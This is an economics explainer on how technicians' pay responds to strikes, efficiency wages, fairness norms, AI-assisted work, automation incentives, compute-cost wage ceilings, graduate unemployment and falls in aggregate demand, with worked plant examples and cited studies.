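Highly automated plants can also keep running during a strike. When more than 600,000 employees of the Bell telephone system in the United States struck for about three weeks in August 1983, automatic switches still connected the calls that customers dialled themselves, and managers stood in for operators, though installations and repairs fell behind. Oil refineries have also operated during strikes with supervisors at the controls.

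An automated line needs technicians mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose that during a technicians' strike supervisors can deal with most faults, but one they cannot fix occurs on average every five weeks and stops the line until the strike ends. The chance that the line is still running after four weeks is then about 45 per cent, and the plant can expect to lose about 1.2 weeks of output over that time, instead of four. Its expected loss in sales falls from $1.5 million to about $480,000. Technicians who have maintained the machines well have therefore weakened their strike threat, at least for the first month. A longer strike is more dangerous for the plant because worn parts go unchanged and the supervisors tire.

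Carrying out the threat can also weaken the technicians' position in the next round of bargaining. A manager who has lost a week's output to 20 people has a reason to buy simpler machines, hold more stock or sign a remote contract, all of which lower p.

### Paying for effort

In the bargaining formula, the plant pays more than the outside option because it has to. Employers may also choose to pay more. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that when an employer cannot watch everyone, higher pay than they could get elsewhere gives workers something to lose if they are caught shirking. Economists call this higher rate an efficiency wage.

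Caldwell, Dube and Naidu give a simple version. Let c be what the effort costs the worker, in dollars a year, and let q be the chance that the employer catches and dismisses a worker who shirks. The worker does the job properly only if:

pay ≥ b + c ÷ q

A technician's carelessness is hard to detect, since a skipped inspection may cause a fault months later. If avoiding the effort is worth $2,000 a year to the technician and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the plant has to pay $20,000 above the outside option. For a loader, whose idleness is obvious, a 50 per cent chance of being caught would reduce the premium to $4,000.

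The premium is a fixed sum on top of b, so any change in b changes pay by the same amount. If general pay falls by $6,000, pay for the technician on the custom-built line would fall from $60,000 to $54,000, twice the drop that the bargaining formula gives with k at 0.5. Pay for a technician who could start a $90,000 job the next day would stay at $110,000. A surplus of technicians would be different, because a dismissed technician might then be out of work for a long time, and employers could rely partly on the fear of that instead of on high pay. A surplus of loaders makes loaders easier to discipline, but it does not make a technician whom three other plants want to hire more afraid of dismissal.

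The monopsony review cites evidence that pay affects effort. In Emanuel and Harrington's work on a large warehousing firm, a higher starting wage reduced turnover and raised productivity. However, the Austrian results count against the strictest version of the theory, in which employers set pay just high enough to make dismissal hurt. If they did, better unemployment benefits should have forced them to pay more.

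George Akerlof and Janet Yellen proposed another reason in 1990. They argued that workers put in less effort when they are paid less than they think fair, and that their idea of a fair wage depends partly on what others in the firm earn. This concern for fairness raises the pay of the lower-paid group most. Loaders who see technicians on $100,000 may resent a cut to $36,000, so the plant may keep loaders' pay above the level the surplus would otherwise produce and hire fewer of them. General pay then falls less, unemployment rises more, and any link from general to technical pay through b weakens.

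Concerns about fairness can also hold down technicians' pay, because general workers may expect a raise when technicians get one. Hiring a 21st technician at $110,000 already meant raising the pay of the other 20. If the 200 general workers then expect 5 per cent more, they cost another $400,000 a year, and the manager has even more reason to leave the post empty. A large surplus of general workers could weaken this effect, since loaders who fear for their jobs are less likely to slow down in protest. The surplus might then raise technical pay, although nobody seems to have measured this.

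The evidence is better for comparisons between people in similar jobs. The monopsony review describes a study of a national retailer in which workers' decisions to quit depended strongly on the pay of close co-workers and only weakly on pay elsewhere. Firms that find internal pay comparisons expensive can contract out the lower-paid work, and research on Germany found that high-paying firms did so more often. Once an agency employs the cleaners, the plant can let their pay fall with the market and raise the technicians' pay without upsetting anyone on its own payroll.

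### Open bidding for AI researchers

Leading AI researchers have portable skills, and employers bid openly for them in 2025 and 2026. When two companies bid for the same researcher, the one that values the researcher less drops out once the price reaches its limit. That limit becomes the researcher's outside option, and pay ends up somewhere between the two companies' valuations.

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses (Fortune, 2025). According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's chief technology officer told employees that the company had offered such sums only to a few people in leadership roles, and as total pay rather than signing bonuses. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, reportedly received a package worth $200 million over several years.

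Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down $125 million from Meta, which then offered him about $250 million over four years. Kumaresan (2025) describes the negotiation in *Meet Matt Deitke, Meta's Jaw-Dropping $250M AI Recruit*, citing a *New York Times* report. Meta must have valued Deitke at far more than its first offer. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at $300 million over four years. These included compensation for shares that recruits gave up by leaving, which suggests that unvested shares had partly served as a non-compete clause. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce such clauses for ordinary employees.

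These packages are unusual even at Meta. Fortune reported that the median pay of its research scientists was about $400,000 a year, while Deitke's package averages over $60 million. The median chief executive of a large listed US company earned $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The reported figures come mostly from unnamed sources, and much of the money may depend on the recipient staying for years or on the share price.

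Pay rose lower down as well, particularly in China. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a researcher whose pay tripled from 1 million to 3 million yuan after a change of employer. Colleagues had guessed the rise was 50 per cent, and they all revised what they thought they were worth when they heard the real figure. One recruiter it quotes counted about 200 people in the country who could lead the training of a very large model. Employers were paying partly for knowledge of which experiments had already failed, which researchers remember and can use anywhere.

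An employer's valuation of a worker can also include what it would lose if a rival hired that person. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on a Chinese business site, argues that this defensive motive explains the highest offers, and that the premium comes from the current bottleneck, not the individual. It would shrink if the bottleneck moved or employers ran short of cash. The essay also cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. High pay did not keep people in place, and the outside offers that had raised it were still available after they joined.

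The number of employers competing for senior AI researchers is already changing in China. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes a recruiter who says only about a dozen companies there can still afford to spend heavily on training large models from scratch. More than 100 senior people left the biggest internet firms within a year for start-ups, rival laboratories and older industries that want to use AI, while top pay reached 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). Researchers who can only train large models from scratch now have fewer possible employers, while those who can also apply the models elsewhere have more.

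Employers kept bidding for top AI staff while junior software hiring slowed. That fits the case of the portable skill, where a surplus of less specialised workers does not change b. It is weak evidence, though, because spending on AI was growing so fast that top pay would probably have risen whatever happened to junior programmers. Much less money also depends on a plant technician's decisions. A wrong decision about how to train a large model can waste tens of millions of dollars, while a technician's mistake may cost the plant a day's output, or $55,000. Most technicians have no second employer bidding for them in public, and the German survey's typical raise of 6 per cent is a better guide to what an outside offer would bring them.

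## When technical pay falls too

In the bargaining examples, a technician with a portable skill could fall back on a $90,000 offer from another plant. That offer lasts only while technicians are scarce at other plants too, and several changes could end the scarcity at all of them at once.

### When AI widens access to expert work

A loader who follows a remote engineer's instructions can already replace a technician for some jobs. An AI system that explains faults could serve every plant in the district at once, without taking up an engineer's time. If it enabled 1% of the district's 10,000 general workers to do technical work, technical pay would fall to $90,000, as in the first district example when 100 newcomers had the skill. If a glut had doubled the number of general workers, 1% would be 200 people, and technical pay would fall to about $80,000. The size of the surplus therefore affects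 technical pay once some general workers can do technical work.

Experiments on AI assistance have mostly compared stronger and weaker workers in the same job. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten recent studies of this kind, eight of them randomised trials. AI narrowed the gap in seven: advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gap in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. None of the ten studied people who repair machines. They also tested only differences within a job, such as whether AI helps a weak copywriter catch up with a strong one, and not whether it would let a warehouse worker write advertisements.

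Benzell and Myers attribute the mixed results to how workers' skills at different tasks are correlated. In the simplest version of their model, a job has two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of a worker's skills at the two tasks. Workers hand a task to the AI only if it does the task better than they do. Suppose that fixing a machine takes diagnosis and handwork. A technician has a skill of 9 at diagnosis and 4 at handwork, a novice has 1 at both, and the AI can only diagnose.

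| AI's skill at diagnosis | Technician's output | Novice's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 36 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The gap narrows until the AI is as good at diagnosis as the technician. After that, the technician uses it too and gains more from it because of better handwork, so the gap widens again. An experiment with an early AI system could therefore show the gap narrowing, and one with a later system could show it widening. The ratio, however, falls to 2 and stays there.

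The number of novices needed to do one technician's work matters more to an employer. Without AI, a plant would need six, at a total of $240,000 a year. With an AI system whose skill at diagnosis is 9 or more, it needs only two if they can divide the faults between them, at a total of $80,000 plus the cost of the system. If a surplus of workers cuts general pay to $34,000, the two novices cost $68,000. A technician earning $100,000 would then compete directly with people looking for loading jobs.

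The result changes if the worker who is better at one task is worse at the other. A controls engineer with a skill of 9 at diagnosis and 1 at handwork produces 3, and a mechanic with 1 at diagnosis and 4 at handwork produces 2. An AI system with a skill of 4 at diagnosis raises the mechanic's output to 4 and leaves the engineer's at 3. A robot with a skill of 4 at handwork would instead raise the engineer's output to 6 and leave the mechanic's at 2. Benzell and Myers show that two skills can be negatively correlated within a firm even if they are positively correlated in the population. That could happen in a plant if managers reject applicants who are weak at both tasks and people who are strong at both find better-paid work elsewhere.

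The model assumes that workers know when the AI is better than they are. In the consulting and entrepreneurship experiments, some people did worse with AI than without it, which suggests they trusted it too much. A novice in a plant would have trouble spotting a wrong diagnosis, and the plant can lose an extra day's output as a result. Plants may therefore keep technicians to check the AI's advice, though probably fewer than 20.

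### When high pay attracts machines

Employers can also respond to high pay by buying equipment that needs less of the skill. Suppose a monitoring system costs $900,000 to install and saves the work of three technicians for four years. When technicians earn $100,000 a year, it saves $1.2 million (ignoring interest), so the plant buys it. At $70,000 it would save only $840,000, so the plant would not buy it. But a plant that installed the system during a shortage will keep using it after pay drops to $70,000, because it has already spent the $900,000. A temporary shortage can therefore reduce demand for technicians for years.

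Acemoglu and Restrepo ask which jobs attract machines in this way. In their model, each group of workers has a base wage, which it earns in jobs that pay no rent, and some tasks pay a fixed mark-up on top. A firm automates a task when:

base wage × mark-up ÷ worker's output ≥ cost of a machine per unit of output

Suppose a union contract sets packers' pay at $54,000 in one plant, while the same people could earn $40,000 elsewhere. A machine that replaces one packer costs $50,000 a year. The plant automates and saves $4,000, but the packer loses $14,000. Together they are $10,000 worse off, because the plant spends $50,000 on a machine to free someone whose work elsewhere is worth $40,000. A plant that paid $40,000 would have kept the packer.

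The 35 per cent mark-up in this example matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the United States between 1980 and 2016, when automation moved people out of jobs that paid, on average, about 35 per cent more than their alternatives. They identified such jobs from pay differences between industries and occupations for similar workers, the losses people suffered after being laid off, and quit rates, since people seldom leave a job that pays a rent. Within groups of similar workers, automation reduced pay most for those between the 70th and 95th percentiles, while the lowest-paid had no rent to lose.

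On these estimates, automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in pay inequality between groups since 1980. Weaker demand for the groups whose tasks machines took over accounts for 42 of those percentage points, and lost rents account for the other ten. Cheaper production raised productivity by about 3 per cent over the period, but the loss of good jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. These results depend on the assumption that mark-ups stay fixed. In the example, the packers could have kept their jobs by accepting $49,000, and both they and their employer would have been better off than with the machine.

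Acemoglu and Restrepo do not count high pay for specialised skills, or extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous work, as a rent. Their definition is narrower than the one used to calculate the technicians' $45,000 rent, which counted everything above the cost of training. Under the narrower definition, a technician earns a rent only if pay is high because of a licence rule, a union agreement or an efficiency wage. If $100,000 is simply the price of a scarce skill, other plants would pay it too, and a machine that does the work for $90,000 saves the economy $10,000. The plant has the same reason to buy the machine whether or not the $100,000 includes a rent. It has no more reason to replace a technician who earns twice as much for doing twice as much work than to replace anyone else, because it compares cost per unit of output.

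High pay has not always led quickly to automation. In 1962 Killingsworth observed that automation had spread furthest in industries such as cars, oil refining and chemicals, where managers could easily reassign duties. It had made little progress in construction, shipping, railways and printing, where separate crafts guarded their tasks. When jets eliminated much of the flight engineers' work, several airlines added a fourth person to the cockpit to satisfy both the engineers' and pilots' unions. Some of the craft industries were probably harder to automate anyway. A building site, for example, changes every week. Killingsworth expected automation to spread to these industries as equipment became cheaper and more flexible.

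### The cost of a machine as a ceiling

When a machine can do a technician's entire job, its cost limits what technicians can earn, however few of them there are. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out this limit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all valuable work given enough computing power. In Restrepo's model:

highest lasting pay = computing needed to reproduce a year's work × price of that computing

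If a system that did everything a technician does cost $80,000 a year in computing, including the energy its machines use, plants would stop paying technicians $100,000 once they had time to install it. Pay would not fall to zero, because computing always has other valuable uses, and a person who does the work frees it for them. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI but to stop growing with the economy, so that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power.

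In Restrepo's model, when AI and people do the same work side by side, each worker is paid the value of the computing they save, however many loaders there are. The skill premium then depends only on how much computing it takes to do a technician's work compared with a loader's. A surplus of general workers still matters in work that AI has not taken over. There, Restrepo argues, plentiful workers keep pay too low for automation to be worthwhile.

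A technician may not be more expensive to copy than a general worker. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds to the model the observation that tasks people find easy, such as seeing, moving and handling objects, often need far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. If physical tasks need enough computing, people go on doing them for a long time. They continue indefinitely if the supply of computing stops growing or the tasks cannot be copied at any price. A loader's pay could then have a higher ceiling than that of an engineer who interprets data all day.

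The paper puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second, and Restrepo quotes estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By those figures, that capacity equals 10,000 to a million brains. But AI systems already do many tasks with much less computing than a brain is thought to use, so brain estimates are a poor guide to how much computing it takes to copy any particular job.

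Maintenance combines interpreting data with physical repair. Software can read a controller's fault log, compare a motor's vibration with records of earlier failures, and turn a manual into step-by-step instructions. A repair may also require reaching a worn part, freeing a seized bolt and judging by feel whether a bearing runs smoothly. Robots handle known parts in prepared positions more cheaply than they handle a machine that has broken in a new way, though the cost difference is shrinking as they improve. The pay ceiling is therefore probably lower for technicians who mainly interpret data than for those who also carry out the repair.

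*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models automation as advancing through tasks in order of the computing they need, starting with those that need the least. While enough tasks remain for people, labour is scarce relative to machines and wages stay high. The paper finds that once automation passes a threshold, which can happen before machines can do every task, another worker adds no more than another machine would, and wages fall steeply to what the machine earns. Rising pay for technicians would therefore be weak evidence that their position is safe.

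Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show that AI can remove the extra pay that workers get for being scarce without removing any jobs. Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help the others work together. Without AI, coders and writers each earn about 4.15 and coordinators 2.41, in units of what it costs to run one copy of an AI agent. Firms then gain access to an agent that matches the average person working alone, and they can run any number of copies. Teams of people still outperform the AI, because a coder and a writer together have strengths that identical copies lack, and all 14 people keep their jobs. But firms staffed by AI add so much output that the price of output falls to what the AI costs to run. Pay falls to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators.

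If the AI becomes better than anyone at both coding and writing, the coders' and writers' pay falls to 0.39, which they accept because they could get only 0.25 elsewhere. If they could get 1 elsewhere, their jobs would disappear. The jobs disappear gradually when AI replaces people within mixed firms. In another case, all twelve workers lose their jobs at once because firms staffed only by AI undercut those staffed only by people. Imas and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts. For the plant's technicians, the illustrations suggest that a surplus of general workers might keep more of them in technical work but at lower pay, because it would reduce what they could earn elsewhere.

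### When the technically trained become the surplus

A scarce skill can also lose value if too many people have learned it by the time demand slows. In the free-entry example, 350 newly trained technicians brought pay in the district down to $55,000, just enough to repay their training. If demand fell by ten per cent as they qualified, pay would drop to about $44,000. They would be worse off than if they had never trained, but they would stay, since general work pays $40,000 and they cannot recover the years they spent learning. If demand fell by 15 per cent, technical work would pay no more than loading. Lower general pay would then allow technical pay to fall further, even though no loader had become a technician.

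American computing graduates have faced a milder version of this. Computing degrees grew for a decade, in a pattern that resembles the start of a cobweb, and the graduates now have more trouble finding work than most. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes unemployment rates by subject for graduates aged 22 to 27, using an annual census survey whose results appear more than a year late. *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) covers the early 2026 release, which uses 2024 data. Unemployment was 7 per cent for computer science and 7.8 per cent for computer engineering, while anthropology had the highest rate of any subject, at 7.9 per cent. *US computer engineering grads face double the unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2025) gives the 2023 rates for the two computing subjects as 6.1 and 7.5 per cent. Art history graduates had a rate of 3 per cent that year.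 Physics graduates had a rate of 6.6 per cent in 2024, according to Skinner's summary for SSTI, an American innovation-policy non-profit.

News reports have read too much into these figures. The Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* points out that the survey reaches few graduates in any one subject. The true unemployment rate for computer engineering graduates in 2023 could have been anywhere from 4 to 11 per cent, so the 0.3-point rise the following year may mean nothing. Among all computing and information graduates, unemployment rose from just under 4 per cent in 2022 to just under 6 per cent in 2023. Yet 90 per cent of them had a job in 2023, a higher share than in any year of the decade before the pandemic.

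Unemployment rates also do not show how many graduates work in jobs that do not usually need a degree. The New York Fed found that 41.5 per cent of all recent graduates were in such jobs in the first quarter of 2026, while about 5.7 per cent were unemployed. Neither figure shows what computing graduates earn. Computing graduates also hold only about 30 per cent of jobs in computer occupations, so the subject and the occupations overlap only partly. For young graduates in those occupations, job growth stopped for much of 2023 and 2024 and may since have picked up. Over the five years since the pandemic began, it was still four times as fast as for young graduates generally.

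Unemployment among computing graduates jumped between 2022 and 2023, when AI coding tools could write short pieces of code but seldom finish a whole task. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and large technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. Higher rates and over-hiring therefore explain the start of the slump better than AI does. AI is a stronger candidate for what followed, given the widening gap in payroll records between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to it.

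Employers often blame AI for layoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 layoffs by technology companies in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in over half the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. But a company that hired too many people has a reason to blame AI instead of admitting a mistake. The 2025 layoffs were also concentrated in customer support, operations and middle management, so they are weak evidence about programmers.

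The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes the weak job market for young graduates to a general slowdown in hiring rather than to technology. Employers in all industries are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. The information sector, where AI should have had the most effect, employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates. This explanation fits graduates as a whole well, but it fits less well with the higher unemployment among computing graduates, which probably also reflects the number of new degrees and the slowdown in technology hiring.

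The computing case shows that a technical degree does not guarantee a scarce skill, but young programmers differ from the plant's technicians in two ways. AI can do programming entirely on a computer. Universities could also expand computing courses by adding students to lectures, whereas an apprentice needs a machine to work on and an experienced technician to watch.

### When demand falls for everyone

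All these cases change the supply of a particular skill or the need for it. A general fall in spending reduces the demand for technicians along with everyone else, because plants that sell less need less of every kind of work. If weak sales led the district's plants to want ten per cent fewer technicians at the old pay, and the elasticities of supply and demand added up to 0.6, pay would fall by about 17 per cent, to $83,000. The fall in spending would then cause both the surplus of general workers and the lower technical pay.

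American economists argued about this in the early 1960s, when unemployment stayed above 5 per cent for years. Time's *The Economy* reported that in 1961 the Federal Reserve chairman, William McChesney Martin, wanted to retrain the unemployed and warned that stimulating demand would cause inflation. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, led by Walter Heller, replied that the real weakness was "inadequate demand". By 1963 it was recommending a tax cut of about $11 billion. The Council expected households to spend most of the money, which would raise other people's incomes and spending, until total demand had grown by about $30 billion and unemployment had fallen to 4 per cent.

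Killingsworth, who led the opposing side, argued that technology and the growth of sectors such as education and health care had "twisted" the demand for labour, lowering it for people with little schooling and raising it for those with more. His evidence was that unemployment was rising among the less educated and falling among the better educated. If he was right, extra spending would lead to shortages of skilled workers and cause inflation before unemployment fell to 4 per cent. The Council answered that employers would train people once skills became scarce, and that the less skilled always suffer most when demand is weak. By its figures, when overall unemployment rose by one percentage point, it rose by about two points among teenagers but only a quarter of a point among professional and technical workers, whom employers rarely dismiss when output falls.

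Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 per cent. The rate fell to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965 and 3.3 per cent by early 1969, and most economists took this as proof that the Council had been right. A government commission concluded in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), that judgement was correct for the 1960s but has been disputed since.

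Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, replied that the tax cut had caused only about a quarter of the 2.1-point fall in unemployment. The Vietnam War had lowered the rate by 0.9 points, because the draft took young men out of the labour force and the war encouraged others to stay in college. In 1965 the government started to count people on certain work and training programmes as employed. This change and the growth of those programmes lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, and new definitions in 1967 lowered it by a further 0.2. Without these changes, the lowest unemployment rate would have been about 4.9 per cent.

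The correction for definitions is hard to dispute. It raises the lowest unemployment rate from 3.3 to about 4.0 per cent, which was the Council's target. The war supports Killingsworth's argument less than he suggests, because it also increased government spending. By his own account, about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries. Those jobs came from extra demand, even if not from the tax cut. He also points out that employment of less-educated men fell during the boom. That supports the twist, but the draft had taken many of these men, and their number was shrinking as schooling spread. Consumer prices were rising by more than 5 per cent a year in 1969, as Martin had feared, though heavy war spending could have caused that without any shortage of skills.

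Neither side predicted a collapse in technical pay. The Council's figures showed that technical workers were the best protected from a slump, and Killingsworth described growing demand for them. The evidence from the 1960s therefore suggests that weak demand tends to widen the gap in job prospects between technicians and general workers, at least while employers expect sales to recover.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that automation can itself cause a lasting fall in demand. A plant that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the loss of that worker's spending is spread over every firm. Suppose one of 50 plants replaces a general worker on $40,000 a year with a machine costing $20,000 a year, saving $20,000. The worker recovers a quarter of the lost income from other work or benefits, and used to spend 80 per cent of income on the 50 plants' products. The plants' joint sales fall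 by $24,000 (0.8 × 0.75 × $40,000). The plant that automated bears only a fiftieth of that, or $480, so it gains $19,520. But if every plant does the same, each loses $24,000 in sales for every worker it replaces, which is $4,000 more than it saves.

In this model a plant gains by automating whether or not its rivals do, so even managers who foresaw the problem would still automate. A firm that supplied the whole market would hold back, because it would bear the full loss of sales. Lower wages would reduce the saving from each machine, but in this example general pay would have to drop almost to $20,000 before plants stopped automating. The owners' spending would help only if they spent more on the plants' products than the machines had saved them, which is impossible here. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would remove the incentive, and that retraining,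 a universal basic income and voluntary agreements between firms would not.

The argument works best when the firms stand for a whole economy. Workers in a soap factory spend very little of their pay on soap, so automation there hardly affects soap sales. But in a whole economy, lower prices leave buyers with more to spend on other things, and a central bank can cut interest rates to encourage investment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates what buyers gain from lower prices. They also say the loss of demand may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough, and that layoffs have not yet reached the scale their argument requires.

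Their model has only one kind of worker, but the packing-line example shows what the same loss of demand would do to technicians. Before any change in sales, automation cut the plant's general workers from 200 to 140 and raised its technicians from 20 to 24. In the most extreme case, no displaced packer finds other work, all workers spend all their pay on the plants' products, and other buyers go on spending $10 million a year at each plant. Wages are now 40 per cent of costs. Each fall in sales causes more layoffs and a further fall, until sales settle a sixth lower, at about $16.7 million (ignoring the small cut in price). The plant then needs 20 technicians, as many as before it automated. If workers spent only half their pay on these products, sales would settle about 6 per cent lower and the plant would need 22 or 23 technicians.
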